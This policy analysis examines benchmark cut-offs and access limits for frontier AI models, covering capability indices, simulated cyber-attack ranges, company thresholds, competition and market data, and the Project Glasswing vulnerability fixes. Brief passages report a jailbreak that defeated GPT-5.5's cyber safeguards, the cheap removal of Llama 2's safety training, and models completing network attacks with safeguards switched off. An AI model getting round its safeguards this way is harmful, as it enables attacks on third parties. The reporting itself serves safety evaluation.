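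The combined score measures general ability better than HumanEval does, but it is only slightly more relevant to how dangerous a model is. None of the six benchmarks tests hacking or knowledge of biological weapons. Hobbhahn and colleagues set out to identify models as capable as the most advanced ones, and leave open whether their method is suitable for deciding which models pose a systemic risk.

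### Epoch AI's capabilities index

The Joint Research Centre's method works best if every model takes every test. Epoch AI's index, by contrast, can compare models that took different tests, which makes it easier to keep using the same scale as old benchmarks reach saturation. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the index. It borrows a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

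1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the difficulty is 145.4 and α is 0.21, a model should score 25% at a capability of 140 and 72% at 150. If α is 0.08, the same improvement raises the expected score only from 39% to 59%, so the benchmark separates the two models less clearly.

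Epoch AI's capability scale has no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four usable benchmark results to get a value. Epoch AI estimates o3's capability at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval covers nearly three months of progress at that rate.

The index would be hard to use in law. Epoch AI calculates all the models' values together and notes that one model's value can shift slightly when results for other models are added. A model could therefore cross a legal cut-off even if nobody had changed or retested it. A developer also cannot calculate its model's value from its own results alone, which the Joint Research Centre's formula would allow.

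The index also has little relevance to hacking. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. A specialised hacking model might therefore score low on it despite being dangerous. Epoch AI had to add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to build a separate cyber index. An early version of that cyber index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

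The index may be more useful for spotting automated AI research. If AI began to speed up its own development, models' general ability should rise faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, shows how to detect such an acceleration. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary, reports that Anthropic used its own version of the index to track progress when it evaluated Mythos Preview. But a faster trend is a warning about the whole field or a company's research, and does not show whether a particular model is safe for the public.

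### Attacks on simulated networks

A more direct test is to have the model attack a simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute builds such networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model starts with limited access and has to take control. The Last Ones, its best-known range, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower is another early range. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

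| Range | Model | Full attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy results come from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), and the number of runs comes from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). These results are much better evidence about hacking than any coding score, because the model did what the rule would be meant to prevent, without human help, though in a simulation.

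The simulation was still easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the model can do rather than what the public version will do. Testing without safeguards makes sense for an access rule if users can get around them. The Decoder reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried.

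Running such tests can be fairly cheap. Thesis9 puts the computing cost of the fastest Zero Energy run at about $50, and the institute paid roughly $85 for a long run with Claude Opus 4.5. The experts who design the networks cost more, and their work goes out of date quickly. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026, and by December two models could solve a much harder range in every completed run. The institute's short exercises are also going out of date. Without a tight limit on tokens, recent models solve so many of them that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon.

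A cut-off such as "a model must not complete more than half of its attacks on a given network" would be easy to explain. It would be harder to apply, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Each new cyber range would also need a new cut-off. A cyber range covers only one danger, so a regulator would need separate tests for biological weapons and for automated research.

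### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each describe dangerous abilities in words, run several tests rather than relying on one, and have staff judge whether the results match the descriptions. The companies use some of the same tests. One example is CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attacks built by the testing company Irregular. Epoch AI collected results on it from several companies' reports. Claude Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 0%.

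OpenAI has two main cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general instruction. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. In August 2026 it wrote that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and when it released Astra in September it concluded that the model had reached that level.

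Astra's published results were strong but mixed. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit known flaws in a browser component. According to noze, it scored only 39.0% on a new version with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a larger test of the same kind. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Astra scored 52% on evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

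Irregular's result is hard to reconcile with a definition that mentions hardened targets. OpenAI may use "hardened" less strictly, or may have relied on its own tests. Either way, no single score determined its decision. This helps when a test is misleading, because experts can disregard a saturated benchmark or notice that a model failed for a trivial reason. But outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the definition and the scores alone.

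OpenAI then limited what people could do with Astra instead of closing it to the public. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, the model refuses a wider range of cyber requests and the company monitors more of the conversation. The example rule would have required OpenAI to vet every user, including those who only wanted help with unrelated tasks such as spreadsheets.

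Anthropic had set a stricter limit on Mythos Preview in April, giving it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public around the same time, although the two models had similar results in the UK institute's tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Part of the explanation is that the institute first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI considers the version partners received much stronger. But the companies also had different safeguards and decided for themselves how much risk to accept.

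The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, adds that companies must weigh the benefits to defenders when they set cyber thresholds and choose safeguards. That is reasonable, but two companies with identical test results could then justify different limits. A government that adopted such a threshold would have to decide whose judgement counts, and a developer would need a way to appeal.

### Matching users to capabilities

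A rule can set levels of access between open to everyone and limited to vetted users. In 2026, Toh and Jain proposed sorting AI systems into three tiers. The first would be for learning, with limited models that anyone could download or use anonymously. The second would be for research and business, with registration and checks that grow stricter as models become more capable. The third would be for the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use, for approved purposes and with full records.

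Toh and Jain use benchmark scores as only one of several measures for deciding a system's tier. They consider the scores more accurate than training compute but less accurate than tests of dangerous abilities, which they say should carry the most weight in separating the second tier from the third. The tier also depends on how independently the system acts, the field it is for, its declared purpose and its safety record. A system goes into the highest tier that any of the main criteria indicates, so a developer cannot get a powerful model into the first tier by calling it educational.

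Under this scheme Qwen2.5 7B would probably stay open despite its 82.3% on HumanEval, unless another test revealed a danger. A less capable system could still be placed in the third tier if it could act for long periods without supervision. That makes sense for a finished product, but a developer who publishes only a model may not know what others will build with it. Others could also remove its safety training. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers did this to a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. The original model's tier would then be wrong for the modified one.

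## Would the limits weaken competition?

Even if a rule restricts the models it is meant to restrict, it could leave customers with fewer companies to choose from. A rule that limits access to models scoring above a cut-off hurts the leading developer first and helps its competitors. Once their models also cross the cut-off, the rule favours companies that can afford testing and vetting, and developers of open-weight models lose the most. Figures from June 2026, when the US government restricted two leading developers, show only small shifts between companies.

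The argument that limits weaken competition has four steps:

1. Testing, security and vetting have fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies.
2. Companies that help to write a standard know it first and can prepare for it.
3. Vetted access goes mainly to large customers, who gain an advantage over their smaller rivals.
4. Nobody can confine published weights to vetted users, so a ceiling rule amounts to a ban on open-weight releases above the cut-off.

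### Fixed costs

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of government approval much more easily than a start-up can. He gives no figures, but if testing, security and vetting cost $5 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would pay a quarter of its revenue. Anthropic would pay less than 0.01%, based on the $65 billion a year its revenue was running at in July 2026 (Hammond, 2026, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*).

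How much testing costs depends on the test. Almost any developer can afford to run HumanEval, but a serious test of hacking ability needs a simulated network and experts to build it. Small companies may need such a test too, because a company can come under a rule without paying for a large training run. Phind, a start-up, exceeded the example rule's cut-off by fine-tuning a model that Meta had published.

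Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California and New York do by applying most duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. At that level, a $5 million cost is 1% of revenue. This exemption works for reporting duties but suits an access limit poorly, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. A government could instead pay for the tests itself.

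### Knowing the standard first

Large AI companies have often asked for regulation. Lyons recalls that in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal licensing before the Senate. He accepts that Altman's concern about safety is sincere, but adds that industries have often sought regulation to escape competition. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI released its June 2026 blueprint in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

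A company that has read a draft of the rule can plan its releases around it and hire the right staff before its rivals know what they need. The more the government publishes, the less this helps. Under the example rule, a start-up could download the 164 problems and test its model on the day the rule came out. If the test and cut-off were secret, the companies consulted on the draft would keep their advantage for as long as the secrecy lasted. This part of the argument is therefore a stronger objection to secret thresholds than to thresholds in general.

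### Large customers

When a developer or a government has to approve each user, it will probably start with large, well-known organisations. Forkast reports that about 20 organisations had access to GPT-5.6 Sol during its restricted preview. Anthropic's early partners for Mythos Preview included Amazon and Google, an arrangement that Lyons cites as an example of responsible behaviour. Both are large software companies, and they could use the model to look for flaws in their products when smaller software companies could not.

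Vetting can still allow fairly broad access. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that institutions in about 15 countries eventually got access to Mythos. Anthropic's verification scheme for security work also accepts applications from qualifying professionals. But reviewing each application takes the developer time, which is much easier to justify for a customer who spends $1 million a year than for one who spends $1,000. Published criteria for access, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes, would make it harder for developers to pass over small customers.

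### Open weights above the cut-off

The fourth step is the strongest because it follows from how open-weight models work. A company that hosts its model can comply with the example rule by checking its users, but an open-weight developer whose model scores 67% or more has to host the model itself or keep it private.

NTIA's *Recommendations*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, discuss a ban on sharing model weights that would still let the public use hosted versions. They describe this as less extreme than closing a model to the public altogether, but conclude that such restrictions would impose "substantial burdens" on the open-weight ecosystem and should require significant evidence of risk. The example rule is stricter, because only vetted users could use the hosted version.

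The limits would also burden companies other than the developer that use open weights to build their own products, run models on their own computers and avoid dependence on a single supplier. Phind could compete with GPT-4 on short programming problems only because Meta had published the weights of Code Llama. If developers couldn't publish the weights of models above the cut-off, such companies would have to use older models or buy from the companies they want to compete with.

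Developers' positions on open weights partly reflect their commercial interests. In July 2026 Nvidia, which sells chips to companies that run open models, organised a letter against restrictions on them. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the three leading closed-model developers were missing from the first list of signatories. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, but Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not. This fits the theory that leaders gain from limits on open models, but it doesn't show why Anthropic declined.

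### How a ceiling helps followers

The limits could instead help competition, because a ceiling rule restricts the best models. A company whose model scores below the cut-off can sell to everyone, including customers the leader has to turn away. It also pays little for compliance and has time to catch up.

That time is valuable because leads are short. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average gap between open and closed models at about four months. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the gap in hacking ability was four to seven months. If a 30-day government review delays a release by its full length, it uses up a quarter of a four-month lead. The months of the lead are also the leader's most profitable, since Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new ability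 falls fastest just after a model first reaches it.

On this view, a ceiling rule mainly handicaps the company with the best product, which loses the general public as customers. This is the opposite of the usual complaint about regulation, which is that it favours large companies because they can bear its costs more easily.

Three things reduce the benefit to followers. First, the example rule lets the leader keep using its model internally, so its engineers can build the next model with a tool their rivals cannot buy. Second, followers learn from public models by training on their outputs, as Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese developers of doing, according to Gordon. This is harder when only vetted users can reach the model. Third, the benefit lasts only while the followers stay below the cut-off, and Phind's model passed GPT-4's published score after five months.

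### Three companies under three versions of the rule

The example rule affects companies differently as their models improve. In a hypothetical case with invented scores, a leader and a follower both offer hosted models, and a third company publishes its model's weights. Their models score 80%, 64% and 60% on HumanEval at first, and 92%, 84% and 78% a year later.

A fixed cut-off of 67% helps the smaller companies and later harms them. At first, the rule restricts only the leader, so the follower and the open-weight developer gain customers who would have preferred the leader's model but cannot have it. A year later, all three models are above the cut-off. The leader and the follower must both vet their users, but the leader has a better model and a year's practice at vetting. The open-weight developer cannot publish its new model at all, though its old one stays in circulation.

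Suppose instead that the cut-off is 90% of the best score. It starts at 72%, and only the leader is above it. A year later it has risen to 82.8%, and the follower is now restricted too, by just over one point. The follower might do better to sell a slightly weaker version that scores 82% to the general public. The open-weight developer can publish its 78% model, and can keep publishing new ones as long as they score below the cut-off. The leader can never escape the limit by waiting, because the best score is always above 90% of itself.

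In the third version, the cut-off stays at 67% but open-weight models are exempt. After a year, the two hosted models are closed to the general public, while anyone can download the third. The open-weight developer gains most. The follower is in the worst position, because it has to vet its users and its model is not the best one available to them. It could become exempt by publishing its weights. That would increase competition but defeat the rule, since anyone could then download a model that scores 84%.

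| Version of the rule | Restricted at first | Restricted after a year | Who gains after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off of 67% | Leader | All three | Leader |
| 90% of the best score | Leader | Leader and follower | Open-weight developer |
| Fixed cut-off, open models exempt | Leader | Leader and follower | Open-weight developer |

Mozilla reports that on September 1, 2026, the top four models on a widely used index were closed and the next four were open-weight. A fixed cut-off just below the fourth model's score would have restricted only closed models at first, but within months it would have begun to block open-weight releases.

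The example leaves out foreign companies, which a national rule may not reach. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Meta released a strong American open-weight model in October 2026 and that the start-up Reflection announced one of its own. Without those two, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. A US ban on open-weight releases above a fixed score could have stopped Meta and Reflection, but American users could still have downloaded the Chinese models.

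### Complaints about the US framework

The framework that the White House completed in August 2026 comes closest to combining a relative cut-off with an exemption for open models. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the framework will probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. The review is voluntary, but industry executives consider it risky to skip, especially if someone later finds a safety problem. The framework therefore appears to burden only the three leaders.

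The complaints have come mostly from smaller companies. The companies at the White House briefing on August 4 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. According to Semafor, some in the industry fear that companies that missed the briefing know too little about the review to volunteer for it.

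Twenty-eight organisations wrote to President Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security reasons, but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could distort the market and lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Most of the signatories are advocacy groups and think tanks rather than small AI developers, and the letter contains no example of a company that has lost business.

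Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes a fear that customers may come to prefer closed models that they regard as "government-approved", which would make an exemption from review a disadvantage. Companies that work with open weights are not sure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

Other observers think the exemption helps those companies by leaving them fewer obstacles while they catch up. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, former White House adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian says the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seems to fear an oligopoly of closed models more than competition from China.

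Both effects are plausible, but for different customers. A bank's compliance department might insist on a model that the government has examined, while a start-up would probably care more about price. No sales figures yet show whether either effect is large. The government could reduce the first effect cheaply by letting open-weight developers volunteer their models for the same review before release.

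### Market shares during the June restrictions

The restrictions on Anthropic's models offer a rough test of whether customers switch. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, withdrew it on June 12 and restored it on July 1. Its older models stayed on sale throughout.

After the suspension, five senators warned that unpredictable limits would drive customers to Chinese models. They pointed out that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled since the suspension (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). But z.ai, a Chinese developer whose shares rose more than 30% in one day that month, had just released a new model, GLM-5.2, and its shares had already gained more than 800% since January. Share prices also reflect what investors expect, which may differ from what customers do.

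Data from four companies give more direct evidence. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) uses traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers a similar service. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) and Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) use business payments those companies handle.

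| Source | Measure of Anthropic's position | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quantitative Analysis* | Share of tokens on OpenRouter | 20.7% (June 9–15) | 17.6% (June 23–29) | Not given |
| Vercel | Share of spending on Vercel's gateway | 65% (May) | 61% (June) | Not given |
| Ramp | Share of US businesses paying Anthropic | 41.0% (May) | 42.4% (June) | 43.5% (July) |
| Slash | Share of card spending on AI platforms | Not given | 47.6% (June) | 67.9% (July) |

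The results are mixed. Anthropic lost a few points on the two gateways, where customers can change models easily, but gained business customers in Ramp's data. Vercel notes that 61% was in line with April. Slash's figures suggest a strong recovery in July, but they cannot show a fall in June because there is no figure for May. A few large purchases can also shift them. Hammond reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the restriction, and then rebounded.

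The evidence of a move to Chinese models is weaker than the headlines suggested. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM-5.2 took most of the share that Anthropic lost, because GLM rose from zero to 6.7% of OpenRouter's traffic in two weeks. The zero is misleading, since the paper's own daily figures show an older GLM model handling nearly 2% of traffic in early June. Over the same two weeks, the combined share of the four other Chinese companies it lists fell from 67.6% to 59.1%, a loss of 8.5 points compared with Anthropic's 3.1. GLM-5.2 may therefore have won more users from other Chinese models than from Claude.

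GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, four days after the suspension, at about a fifth of the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, so nobody can separate the effect of the restriction from that of a cheap new model. On Vercel's gateway, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, but most of that growth came from DeepSeek. Open-weight models still received less than 4% of spending, and the four leading US developers received 95%.

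Ramp tracks the share of businesses spending on AI that use platforms offering open and Chinese models, though these platforms also offer closed models. The share rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, or about a quarter of a percentage point a month. It reached 6.4% in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Growth was therefore much the same after the restrictions as before them. In June, 93% of the businesses on these platforms were also paying Anthropic, which suggests they were adding cheaper models for some tasks while keeping their existing supplier.

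None of these datasets follows individual customers from a restricted model to its replacement, so the number who switched because of the limits is unknown. Ramp covers only American businesses, but the government's order was aimed at foreign nationals, so foreign customers had the most reason to worry. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and few companies had built anything on it, so losing it was less disruptive than losing a model they had relied on for a year would be.

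Price may also have mattered more than politics. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, compared with $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (2026) found that a month after Fable 5 returned, it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic. Hammond's sources say this was mainly because of its price and because older models can do most of the work. Data retention rules that came with its return also put some customers off.

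However, the senators were mainly concerned about the future. They argued that customers who cannot tell when a US model might become unavailable will plan around that uncertainty. Three months of data cannot rule that out. A published cut-off would reduce the uncertainty because customers could see in advance which models were likely to face limits.

### Market concentration after the EU's data protection law

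Economists have measured how an earlier technology rule, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), affected competition. The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and restricts how companies collect and use personal data. Many websites share such data with outside vendors that place advertisements or count visitors.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the GDPR took effect. One week afterwards, the websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors than smaller ones, especially vendors owned by Google and Facebook. Concentration among vendors rose by 17% on an index that adds up the squares of companies' market shares. Ten companies with equal shares score 0.10, and two score 0.50. The overall increase disappeared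 by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect to six months after. Websites cut back their use of web technology vendors, including websites the law did not cover. Google lost business too, but less than its rivals, so its market share rose in advertising and analytics.

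Both studies compare the market before and after a single date, so other changes in 2018 could explain part of the result. But two teams using different data both found that concentration rose among the same kinds of vendor.

The closest parallel with the GDPR concerns the fear about "government-approved" models. The GDPR makes websites responsible for how their vendors handle personal data, which gave them a reason to keep the vendors they trusted most. If a bank could be blamed for using an AI model that no one had reviewed, it would have a similar reason to choose a large developer. The example rule creates no such liability for customers, so this effect should be weaker.

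The GDPR applies to vendors of all sizes, whereas a ceiling rule exempts weaker models. The GDPR is therefore a poor guide to the early period, when only the leader is above the ceiling. It becomes a better guide once most developers have crossed a fixed ceiling and all of them have to pay for compliance. Even then, a small vendor could still offer its main product under the GDPR if it followed the rules, while a fixed ceiling would stop an open-weight developer from publishing its best model at all.

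## Would the limits slow progress?

A market can lose competitors and still produce stronger models, so the effect of access limits on progress needs its own evidence. Progress can mean that companies develop stronger models, that more people use them, or that researchers and security teams get more done with them. An access limit directly slows use and the work that depends on it. It slows development only indirectly, because the example rule lets a company keep training models and using them internally. The company loses revenue from the general public, so it has less money to build the next model and less to gain from building it.

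A limit based on coding ability is unusually broad. The skill that helps an attacker write malicious software also helps a biologist analyse data, a shop automate its orders and a hospital repair its systems. The example rule would make all of them apply for vetting. Small open-weight models were already scoring above its cut-off in 2023, so by now the rule would leave unvetted users with very few models.

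Lyons argues that government approval also harms development by making companies standardise their products to meet the requirements, which leaves them fewer ways to compete. This is a fair worry about a licence that prescribes how a model must behave, but it hardly applies to the example rule, which sets no requirements for a model's design.

### The cost of waiting

The time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues measured double about every 110 days. If that trend continues, the length of task a model can do grows by a factor of 2^(d/110) during a wait of d days.

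| Wait | Factor |
|---|---|
| 12 days | 1.08 |
| 30 days | 1.2 |
| 90 days | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 3.2 |
| 1 year | 10 |

Suppose the best public model could manage 27-hour tasks if releases weren't delayed. If every release were delayed by 30 days, the best public model would manage 22-hour tasks. With a 12-day delay, the time between GPT-5.6's preview and its clearance, it would manage 25-hour tasks.

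The calculation assumes that growth is steady, that the wait doesn't slow development, and that a longer time horizon makes a model proportionally more useful. The last assumption is the weakest. Many customers don't need the newest model, as Ramp's data on Fable 5 suggest, so a short wait affects them little. The actual wait may also be shorter or longer than the official one. A developer can shorten it by finishing its own tests during the government review. But under the US order, the 30 days come before the release to other trusted partners, so the public may wait longer.

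The factor for a 30-day wait depends on how fast the horizons grow, so it would stay the same even if every measured horizon were three times too long. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time varied by up to 10%, which puts the 30-day factor between 1.19 and 1.23. If METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, the true doubling time could differ from the measured one, but this possible bias remains untested.

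Naam (2026) makes a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times the task length OpenAI observed internally and 41 times the length Google observed. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. If task lengths in real work doubled only every seven months, they would grow by a factor of 1.1 during a 30-day wait. The calculation is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what users lose in a short delay.

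Repeated delays add up only if they hold up work on the next model. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months and each one must wait 30 days. If the developer works on the next model during the wait, every release is 30 days late, but the lag doesn't grow. If it can't start the next model until the last one is on sale, perhaps because it needs the revenue, the cycle lengthens from four months to five. The doubling time then rises from 3.6 months to 4.5, and after two years the time horizon is 2.5 times shorter than it would have been. Large developers are probably closer to the first case, because they can use the new model internally while they wait.

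The example rule closes a model to unvetted users until someone changes the rule, not for a fixed period, so the relevant row of the table moves down as time passes. If the leading models kept improving at the current rate, a user held at the cut-off would be about tenfold behind one with full access after a year. Evidence that a 30-day review does little to slow progress therefore does not show that a permanent ceiling would also have little effect.

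### French companies with 49 employees

The best evidence on how companies behave near a regulatory threshold comes from France, where labour law becomes much stricter once a company has 50 employees. It must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. France has a visible surplus of companies with just under 50 employees.

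Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, fitted an economic model of company size to data on all French companies from 1995 to 2007. They estimated that the rules cost the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. Their model treats each company's technology as given, so it cannot show whether the rules also discourage innovation.

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen model companies that choose how much to innovate. They also matched French tax records from 1994 to 2007 with patents. The sample has 182,347 companies, each with between 10 and 100 employees when it first appears, and 4,084 of them filed at least one patent. The share of companies with a patent rises almost in a straight line with size, drops sharply just below 50 employees, and then rises again more slowly.

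Companies near the line might differ from others for reasons unrelated to the rules, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at companies whose export markets grew through no effort of their own. These companies usually patented more in response, but those just below 50 employees increased their patenting much less. This is stronger evidence that the rules caused the dip.

The dip is narrow because the rules sharply reduce the gain from growing only for a company about to cross the threshold. In their model, a company grows by adding product lines, and the rules act like a 2.6% tax on the profits of every company above the threshold. A company with 14 product lines that each earn 1 has about 49 employees at their baseline values. A fifteenth line would bring all its profits under the tax, so they would rise from 14 to 15 × 0.974 = 14.61, a gain of 0.61 instead of 1. At the baseline values, innovation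 per product line is proportional to the square of that gain, so the company innovates over 60% less than one well below the threshold. A company already past the threshold gains 0.974 from each new line and innovates only 5% less.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from companies that innovate less once they reach a certain size, and much less comes from a shortage of new or large companies. The rules discouraged incremental patents but not radical ones, identified by later citations or by the novelty of their text, perhaps because a company that is going to cross the size threshold anyway has a reason to grow well past it.

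Other research on labour law is less consistent. Aghion and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which innovation rose after the government relaxed a rule based on company size. But they also cite research finding that stronger protection against dismissal increased innovation in US states.

### What carries over to AI developers

We can't infer anything about AI from the 5.7% figure, because the French companies were small, patents are a different measure of progress from benchmark scores, and a works council costs a company far less than losing the general public as customers.

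The French companies' pattern of behaviour is more informative. If AI developers behave the same way, the example rule will discourage small steps over the cut-off but do little to discourage large jumps, even though it is meant to control the most capable models. A developer whose next model would score 68% gives up its public market for a slightly better product, so it has a strong reason to stop at 66%. A developer whose next model would score 90% gives up the same market for a much better product.

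Two differences should weaken the effect. French law applies to the whole company once it has 50 employees, whereas the example rule applies to each model separately, so a developer can keep selling its older model to everyone. A model above the cut-off also keeps much of its value, because the developer can use it internally and sell it to vetted customers. The closest match to a French company with 49 employees is a start-up with one product and no large customers. The restrictions of 2026 were too brief to test the effect on a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, since Anthropic's revenue growth recovered soon after they ended.

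### What defenders fixed while Mythos was restricted

Supporters of access limits can accept some delay if defenders use the time well. The main test of this is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found using an older Claude model on an earlier version. The security company Palo Alto Networks issued a release with more than five times its usual number of patches.

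Progress was slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 serious. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects, which had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

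The number of fixed flaws was still low in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 37,966 reported flaws in Anthropic's public record and only 217 marked as fixed. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has an interest in the subject. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the same figures, notes that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws that projects have patched, including some whose maintainers never replied to the report. That is about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. Those fixes may be the larger part of the benefit, but outsiders cannot measure them.

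In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) objected early on that Anthropic asked the public to trust its figures without releasing the details, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The UK institute's simulated attacks are evidence that Mythos was unusually good at exploiting flaws, but if other models can find the same ones, restricting one model gives defenders less of a head start. VulnCheck's data give some support to this concern. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which VulnCheck attributes to other people finding a flaw while the report waits.

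VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could equally be a sign of success, since attackers should rarely be able to exploit a flaw that defenders found first.

Short reviews may not leave enough time for repairs. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, and the industry's convention is to give users about another 45 days to install a patch before anyone publishes the details. Even a flaw found on the first day of a 30-day review will therefore often remain open on many computers when the review ends. A restriction of several months would help more, provided that no competitor releases an equally capable model in the meantime. In this case OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Axios' *New frontier of AI forces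 Trump's heavy hand* described as matching Mythos within about a month of the project's start.

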